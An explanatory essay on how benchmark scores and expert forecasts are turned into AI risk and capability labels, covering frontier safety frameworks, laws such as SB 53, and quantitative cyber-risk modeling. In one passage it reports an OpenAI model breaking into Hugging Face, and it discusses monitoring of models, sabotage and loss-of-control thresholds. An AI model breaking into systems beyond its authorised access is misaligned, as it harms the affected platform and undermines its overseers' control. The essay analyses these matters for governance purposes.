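# Turning Expert Forecasts and Benchmark Scores into Risk and Capability Categories

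## From many judgements and scores to one label

A risk or capability category is a named level, such as "High", "Critical" or "level 3", that stands for a range of values on some underlying scale. Weather services sort hurricanes into five categories by wind speed, rating agencies give borrowers letter grades, and security teams call a software flaw "Medium" or "Critical" based on a score out of ten. In the past few years, AI developers and the governments that regulate them have adopted such categories too. A company tests a new model (a trained AI system), asks specialists what the results imply, and announces whether the model has reached a level that requires the company to add protections.

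Most people see only the label, which usually takes five steps to produce: collecting judgements or scores, combining them, choosing a time period, comparing the result with fixed thresholds, and attaching a name, often with an obligation. Each step involves a choice, and different choices can turn the same judgements or scores into different labels.

### Five steps, with an invented case

Suppose a government office wants to rate one company's AI models. Once a quarter, it tests the company's best model on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Scores on each benchmark run from 0 to 100.

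| Benchmark | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 82 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 86 |
| Biology questions | 61 | 70 |
| Operating a computer | 39 | 58 |
| Average | 64 | 76 |

The choice of what evidence to collect already affects the label, because an ability that nobody tests cannot count towards it. The office could also have asked ten specialists how likely it is that someone will use the model in a serious cyberattack within a year.

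Next the office takes the plain average of the four scores, which is 64 for the first quarter and 76 for the second. A single number that combines many judgements or scores is called an aggregate. A formula for combining experts' forecasts, such as the mean or the median, is called a pooling rule. An aggregate of many benchmark results that places models on one scale is called a capability index. The plain average lets a high programming score make up for a low computer-use score. An office that cared most about a model's weakest point could use the lowest score instead.

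The office then chooses a window, the period over which it measures. One quarter's results can fluctuate, so it averages the two quarters and gets 70. If the model is improving fast, the average lags behind the latest version's score. Forecasts have windows too, so a 5% chance of an attack within one year is a much higher risk than a 5% chance within ten years.

The next step is to compare 70 with the office's cutoffs, the fixed values at which a number moves from one category to the next. The cutoffs are 50 and 75, so 70 falls between them.

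Last, the office converts the number into a label. Below 50 is "Low", from 50 up to 75 is "Medium", and 75 or more is "High". If a model is "High", the company must let outside testers examine its security before release. At 70 the model is "Medium", so the company may release it without the examination. If the office had used only the latest quarter, the number would have been 76 and the examination would have been required. A customer who hears only "Medium" cannot know whether the number was 51 or 74, or that the most recent result was above the threshold for "High".

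### Where such labels appear

Some real systems are simpler than the invented one. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* categorizes hurricanes only by maximum sustained wind speed. Category 1 begins at 74 miles per hour and Category 5 at 157. Using one input avoids having to combine several, but it leaves out storm surge, tornadoes and flooding from rain, any of which can kill.

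Software flaws get a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and the US National Vulnerability Database translates the scores into words. In version 3.0 of the system, 0.1 to 3.9 is "Low", 4.0 to 6.9 "Medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "High" and 9.0 to 10.0 "Critical". Version 2.0 had no "Critical" band, so everything from 7.0 upwards was "High".

American storm forecasting comes closer to the full sequence. In the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks*, forecasters estimate the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of any point on a given day, with separate estimates for tornadoes, wind and hail on the two nearest days. A published table converts each estimate into one of five categories, from "Marginal" to "High". A 15% chance of damaging wind is normally "Slight", but a 15% chance of a tornado is "Enhanced". The category also depends on expected intensity, so a 30% tornado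 probability gives "Enhanced" when forecasters expect ordinary tornadoes and "High" when they expect very strong ones.

The best-known labels in AI come from companies' safety frameworks, which state in advance which model abilities call for which protections. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the design all three share, in which a model that reaches a defined level of capability triggers stronger controls on security and release.

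OpenAI went through most of these steps publicly with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That classification required stronger safeguards. *Safety overview* (2026), published when OpenAI released the model on 3 September, describes stricter isolation of the model inside the company, encryption of its saved copies, monitoring of all its activity, and an alignment evaluation (a test of whether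 the model behaves as its developers intend) that could block internal use.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it puts heavier requirements on the provider. An EU code of practice also calls for a comparison with risk tiers. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), providers choose how much risk they accept, but they must define the tiers in advance, in measurable terms that refer to capabilities.

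California's SB 53, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Developers must be more open about how they define and assess thresholds of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of such risks, according to the bill digest on the news site CalMatters. The law sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage.

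Other labels don't oblige anyone to act. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates the state of AI on nine five-level scales, including language, social interaction and creativity. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs reliably. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the raters used benchmarks where good ones existed and expert judgement where they did not, and that they finalised the published ratings in November 2024. Such labels can also be used in further calculations. The OECD (2026) has since mapped the scales to occupations to estimate which jobs AI could affect.

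### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which extra safety measures are required. A capability threshold is stated in terms of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, gives an example in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025): a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is stated in terms of the probability and size of harm. The standard example, from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

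Older industries have worked with risk thresholds for decades. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

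Testers can look for a capability in the model itself, but risk also depends on who can get hold of the model, how many of them want to do harm, and how good the defences are. If a company gives a model to a hundred vetted researchers and later publishes it for anyone to download, the risk changes even though the capability stays the same. A model can therefore cross a line based on capability without crossing one based on risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give an example from cybersecurity in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, where OpenAI's "High" line refers to what the model can do and Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm.

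Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably. They would use compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because training compute is easy to measure early but is a poor proxy for risk.

The term "capability threshold" has no agreed definition. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that some practitioners use it for an ability together with the protections that would make it tolerable, and others for the ability alone. The narrower sense is more useful for explaining how labels are assigned, because it separates the threshold from the response to crossing it. The same survey uses "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever protections are in place, though that term also has no agreed definition.

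### Comparing a label with what happened

Judging whether a label was good requires waiting to see what happens. Weather forecasters and medical statisticians have done this the longest, and the basic vocabulary comes from them.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example of a well-calibrated medical model, where 30% of the patients assigned a 30% chance of some event go on to have it. Discrimination is how well a score or category separates cases where the event happens from cases where it does not.

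A model can rank cases correctly and still give inaccurate probabilities. In an example from *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model*, a model gives two patients risks of 7% and 1% when their true risks are 70% and 10%, so the ranking is right but the probabilities are far too low. Probabilities can also be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Where it rains on 29% of days, a forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated over the years, but the forecast would never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Developing clinical prediction models* therefore advises assessing both ranking and calibration.

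Nobody can check the calibration of a label like "High" until the people who issue it say what probability it stands for. One can still check discrimination by seeing whether bad outcomes followed "High" more often than "Medium".

For yes-or-no warnings, two rates do most of the work. The World Meteorological Organization, or WMO, hosts a guide with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
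|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of events that the forecasters predicted, here 82 of the 105 rainy days, or 78%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which they issued a warning, here 38 of 260 dry days, or 15%. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event, here 38 of 120, or 32%. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* explicitly warns against confusing it with the rate. When events are rare, the ratio can be much higher than the rate, because even a small share of the many non-events can outnumber the events. Forecasters can raise their hit rate just by predicting rain more often, so it means little without one of the other two figures.

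### Who, or what, should draw the line?

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to respond to 98 statements about AI thresholds. The experts broadly agreed that whoever sets a threshold should be able to justify it, but they did not agree on what would count as a justification. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. People currently offer four kinds of justification.

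One approach is to set the threshold in advance and keep to it. The Frontier Model Forum supports this, arguing that decisions about safety measures otherwise become ad hoc. The EU code reflects a worry that a company will accept more risk once it has a finished model and a launch date.

Another way to set a cutoff is to derive it from harm. On this view, a cutoff of 75 means nothing until someone has shown how the harm to people at 75 differs from the harm at 74. One starts with the amount of harm a society will accept and works back to the capability at which a model would exceed it. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm (attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success) as the common unit for misuse of AI.

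One could instead publish the number and let people set their own thresholds. The Storm Prediction Center (2009) told users that separate probabilities for each hazard gave them substantially more information than its categories did. Mistakes also harm some people more than others, so an airport that is badly disrupted by unexpected fog may want to act on a probability that a motorist would ignore.

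The remaining option is to have specialists judge which label fits after considering the scores, the forecasts and whatever the tests missed. The OECD relied on experts in this way wherever it lacked tests, and OpenAI drew on expert assessments as well as test results before giving Astra its provisional verdict.

Koessler and colleagues combine these answers. They recommend that companies use harm to help set capability thresholds, rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding, and never let a risk estimate alone settle a decision.

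## The case for fixed lines set in advance

When a company tests a finished AI model for dangerous abilities, a bad result costs it money, and the people who interpret that result often work for the company. If the company has already published its threshold, they only have to decide whether the model has reached it, not how much danger is tolerable. If it has, the company must add the protections it promised or publicly change its rule.

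A published line also gives outsiders something to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a company with no stated limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it picks, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. Once the limit is in writing, they can see if the company later retreats from it, and regulators and customers can compare it with other companies' limits.

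Competition makes the need for fixed lines more pressing. Anterola and colleagues argue that when lines are vague or impossible to compare, a company can release models quickly under a weak rule while claiming to keep the same promises as its competitors. This puts pressure on the competitors to loosen their own rules.

Older industries learned many of their safety limits from accidents. AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some of the possible harms, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, would be irreversible. Protections also take time to build, so a company that waits for a test result before deciding what it needs may have nothing ready.

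### From promises to legal duties

Companies accepted this reasoning in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made around an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced those risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, all the frontier AI companies adopted the commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025.

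Two sets of laws now refer to those documents. The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The law gives companies an incentive to choose vague wording, because a regulator can prove a breach of a precise promise more easily than a breach of a vague one.

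A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, and signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office. The code requires measurable risk tiers, so it is stricter about thresholds than SB 53.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practice fits both regimes. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation, so the legal regime has already widened the set of published tiers.

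### The three companies' current wording

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber lines of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as they stood in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks, and OpenAI has announced a revision. Judging by the companies' public announcements, none of the revisions so far has changed the cyber lines in the table.

| Company and level | What a model must be able to do | What follows |
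|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Stronger safeguards, which also cover development |
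| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The company's most rigorous governance and safeguards |
| Anthropic | No cyber line | No commitment tied to cyber ability |

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its lines Critical Capability Levels and applies some protections before a model reaches them. On 17 April 2026, it introduced another type of line, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk.

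OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" the framework so that it covers training as well as release. Two weeks later, the company still used the existing "Critical" line to classify Astra.

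The same August post illustrates the burden of crossing a line. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be "Critical", it required its strictest security for all work involving the model, and many training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, such as running code, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity covered. The slowdown was partly due to another OpenAI model having broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, but the extra monitoring of Astra began on the day of the provisional verdict.

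Anthropic's lines cover different ground. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose skills a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind;
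- AI systems with so much access and responsibility that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely;
- AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams, with AI research as the field Anthropic currently tests.

The research line is the closest to a numerical threshold. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. For the speed-up, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

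Doubling the rate of progress here means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. A doubled rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Crossing this line triggers company plans that include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic tests of how Anthropic's models behave. If the company's next risk report covers a model that has crossed the line and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or if all its competitors have strong protections and Anthropic has yet to catch up.

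### How firmly a published line holds

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the company's own plans, which don't depend on what other developers do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

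This seriously weakens the idea that a published line binds the company that publishes it. A company can rewrite a voluntary rule, and Anthropic did so before the rule had forced it to stop. Supporters of fixed lines can still point out that people noticed the change because the old promise was in print. Anthropic's reason is an argument against binding one company alone, which leaves open the case for binding all of them.

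The research line has also moved. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the line is not crossed if AI tools speed up research a great deal but other factors keep overall progress steady or slow it. Anthropic reasoned that the line should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives little sign of that. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which an outside evaluator checked the company against the line.

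That evaluator was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the line. Zinner (2026) gives the figures in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line.

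Supporters of fixed lines hope for this kind of checking. METR and Anthropic disagreed about a specific quantity under a definition both could read. But the check worked only because Anthropic let METR see the private data, and an estimate of 1.97 is probably too close to the line of 2 for anyone to determine by measurement whether the line was crossed.

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. The day before, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the filing rested on what Anthropic expected from future models and from its overall rate of progress. The words "observe or expect" allow this, which is useful because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so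 a company that waits for proof of acceleration will act late. However, outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept confidential.

### What the surveyed experts wanted

The best available evidence on what specialists think of such lines is a survey by Schuett and colleagues, researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to an OECD network of AI experts and 111 were researchers from outside it. About 44% (166) took part, and 116 finished the questionnaire. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and roughly a quarter of those who gave their sector. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

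| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Combining the first and last rows would be quite far from current practice, in which each company sets its own line and usually judges its own results. Business respondents were less enthusiastic about outside scrutiny. On whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

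The experts were much less sure that thresholds should be numerical values or ranges, and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. When asked whether capability thresholds should determine if development pauses, 21.7% were neutral, and the rest were unusually divided.

The survey is biased toward thresholds, as its designers acknowledge. It included many questions about how to set thresholds but none about whether they are a good idea, which may have suggested to respondents that they are. It was also conducted before any company had classified a model as "Critical".

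### Words and numbers

The obvious objection to all these frameworks is that they define most of their lines in words. Phrases like "severe scale", "significantly help" and "reasonably hardened" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, usually the company itself. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do, and they date from before the 2026 revisions.

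Vague words can also put a line in the wrong place. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic observed that OpenAI's "High" line for cyberattacks depends on a model automating attacks. A model that made human attackers far more effective without automating anything might not count.

One remedy is a rule that turns test results into a level mechanically, such as the one in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Irregular sorts tasks by difficulty, has the model attempt each one several times, and calculates its success rate at each difficulty. The model's level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls below a cutoff chosen beforehand, for example 10%.

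Suppose a model gets these invented results on hacking tasks:

| Difficulty of task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 80% | 45% | 14% | 3% |

With straight lines joining the points, the rate drops to 10% at a difficulty of about 4.4, so that is the model's level. Anyone with the same results and cutoff gets the same answer.

Irregular assesses risk separately from the level, by working out which combinations of abilities would make a particular attack possible. A model poses that risk if it has any one of the combinations. A model that can only write convincing fake emails is not much use for a fully autonomous attack on a large company's network, but the risk is very different if it also has a basic grasp of how to exploit software flaws and move between machines.

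A company could set a fixed line by publishing the tasks' difficulty ratings, the number of attempts and the cutoff before it tests anything. But somebody still has to rate the tasks' difficulty, and Irregular accepts that a single number loses information. The method also fails once a model succeeds on more than 10% of the hardest tasks, because the curve never reaches the cutoff.

Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in 2024 because it had concluded that they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A fixed test can therefore become outdated while the line it is meant to check still applies.

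Anterola and colleagues propose keeping the companies' own wording and adding numbers to it. All developers would share one numerical minimum and one way of measuring it. A company could set a stricter line for itself but not a looser one. To find the minimum, they translate each company's wording into the same unit and look for a value that would cover all of them.

This works better for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks, they judge that OpenAI's "High" line and Google DeepMind's line describe roughly the same harm, so one number for expected harm could serve both. OpenAI's "Critical" line has no counterpart at the other two companies. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any number.

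Automated AI research gave the most usable result. The proposed procedure is to measure AI progress, establish the normal trend, and check whether a new model departs from it, which fits the wording of all three companies. The cyber figures, by contrast, are illustrations based on assumed inputs. Enforcing any floor would require an oversight body with the power to audit companies.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed shared lines, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They want every developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. They would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. They left open who would enforce this.

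Outsiders can't yet check perplexity scores. The ones OpenAI has published come from tests on its own private code, which nobody else can rerun. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and that they don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A common minimum based on perplexity would need a shared body of text that no developer had trained on, and someone independent to keep it secret.

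## The case for deriving the line from expected harm

Even if every developer measured perplexity on the same secret text, someone would still have to decide which score is dangerous. Irregular's method for hacking tasks has the same gap. Its evaluators choose the cutoff beforehand, and the test results give no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 20%. People who want to derive the line from expected harm would instead base it on the damage that people could do with the model.

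Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can set its cyber and biological limits at the same level of risk if it states both in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars. If it sets each limit by looking only at the model's abilities, it may accept far more risk in one field than in the other without noticing. A company also needs to estimate harm to tell how much of it a safeguard removes and whether what remains is tolerable.

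### From harm to a cutoff

To find how much expected harm AI adds, one calculates it with and without AI and subtracts:

added harm = (attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × success probability × harm per success, without AI)

Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Expected harm without AI is 1,000 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 5%, expected harm becomes $100 million, so the model adds $60 million. A regulator that tolerates $50 million of added harm would require protections. If criminals made only 800 attempts a year, the same model would add $48 million, and the regulator would not require protections.

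To turn this into a cutoff on a test, the regulator needs to know which success rate goes with which score. Say the test has five tasks of increasing difficulty, and specialists estimate how often criminals would succeed with a model that can solve each one. These numbers are invented too:

| Hardest task the model can solve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' success rate | 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 8% |
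| Added harm with 1,000 attempts | $0 | $10m | $30m | $60m | $120m |
| Added harm with 800 attempts | $0 | $8m | $24m | $48m | $96m |

The cutoff belongs at task 4 if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and at task 5 if they make 800. This change in the estimate of criminal activity has nothing to do with the model, yet it moves the cutoff by a whole level.

AI can change the other two factors as well. If the model also attracted new criminals and attempts rose from 800 to 1,000, the added harm would be $68 million ($100 million minus $32 million).

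Expected harm is an average, so it can be the same for very different situations, such as a guaranteed loss of $50 million and a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. According to Koessler and colleagues, when regulators limit deaths, they more often set several limits, each pairing a severity with a likelihood.

### How much harm to accept

The regulator's tolerance needs a justification too. Koessler and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries set theirs. Some regulators considered the risks that people already accept, such as driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Few systematically compared costs and benefits.

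The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Shipping regulators tried a more principled method. They calculated the economic benefit aviation produces per death it causes, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. This method would be hard to apply to AI because much of AI's benefit, such as scientific advances, may never appear in anyone's revenue.

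A tolerance also means little unless we know which harms count towards it. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main ways a rocket launch can hurt people. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. A limit that covers one kind of cyberattack should therefore be much stricter than one that covers all cybercrime.

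The most troublesome choice is what to compare the new model with. In the invented fraud case with 1,000 attempts, suppose that competitors' models have already raised the success rate from 2% to 4.5%. A new model that raises it to 5% is part of a $60 million increase in expected harm compared with a world without AI, but adds only $10 million compared with the world as it is. Under the second comparison the model passes easily, and a later model that added as little would pass too. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then justify its own recklessness by pointing to that of the others.

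A company that has fixed its risk tolerance in advance has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to make that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies split them into parts and give each part to separate assessors. They would not base a decision on the estimates alone, mainly because there are few past incidents to learn from.

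### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, has developed a six-step procedure for producing such estimates, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Many of the steps come from nuclear safety. In 1975, American engineers made the first large-scale estimate of the probability of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures whose probabilities they could estimate.

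The procedure starts with a scenario made up of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each would give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the team keeps only those that are common, plausible and likely to change with AI.

Next, the team splits the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It then divides the success probability into stages. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the team multiplies the stage probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier stages worked. Small improvements can therefore compound. If an attack had four stages with a 50% chance each, about 6% of attempts would succeed. Raising each stage to 60% would more than double that, to about 13%.

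The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident reports and crime statistics, and have a specialist review the figures. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person on one occasion.

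Nobody can directly observe how a future model would change each factor, so the team picks a benchmark as a stand-in. The benchmark should still separate the best models from one another, researchers should accept it as a good measure, and its tasks should resemble what the attacker has to do. The team also prefers tasks it can rank by difficulty.

The fifth step connects the benchmark to the factors. The team picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty to represent levels of capability. For each task, it asks specialists to estimate every factor's value if attackers had full access to a model that could reliably solve that task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. The specialists answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again.

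The last step is a simulation. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would give the wrong total, because people tend to report the value they think most likely, while a small chance of very bad outcomes pulls the average up. Instead, a computer picks one specialist at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that person considered plausible, and multiplies the values to get a year's damage. Each result therefore reflects one specialist's view of the attack. The computer repeats this many times and collects the results. Picking each specialist with equal probability is one way to pool their forecasts, and it gives them equal weight.

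The output is a range of possible damage totals for each level of capability, which allows statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". A regulator with a limit in dollars could use these ranges to find the capability cutoff.

### What the cyber study found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. From more than twenty cyber benchmarks, they chose Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

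Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached, nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required each person to estimate ten factors at five levels. Each of these 50 estimates needed a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the person's confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. Each person had to give 200 numbers, plus written reasons, and then do a second round.

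For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest relative increase in phishing. A hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased expected damage further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, so AI seemed to increase both the number of attacks and their success.

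The two exceptions were espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI reduced the estimated damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the drop arose because they often gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

Both the humans and the AI estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by about 6% on average, but the AI's figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. A line derived from the AI's estimates could therefore be much higher than one derived from the humans', and the other eight scenarios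 have only AI estimates.

The human panel also had problems. Its members disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. One specialist gave a value a third of the no-AI figure, apparently without taking that figure into account. Another gave the same answer at all five levels. In the simulation, a minority of very high draws raised the average total damage so much that it fell above the middle half of all results.

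The study also assumed that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate. However, Murray and colleagues think they may have underestimated rare catastrophes, because people find them hard to judge by intuition. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using them to compare risks and decide where to put defences.

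The best model the team considered in its October 2025 simulations solved 55% of Cybench, one of the benchmarks. By July 2026, the top score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who excluded the benchmark because it could no longer separate leading models. Anyone who wanted to keep a line based on Cybench would have to repeat the expert estimates with a harder test.

### A dollar figure for one model

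In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how much damage Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, would add if anyone could use it through the company's servers. They started with $500 billion as the annual cost of cybercrime without AI. This figure comes from a review of 27 earlier estimates and has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

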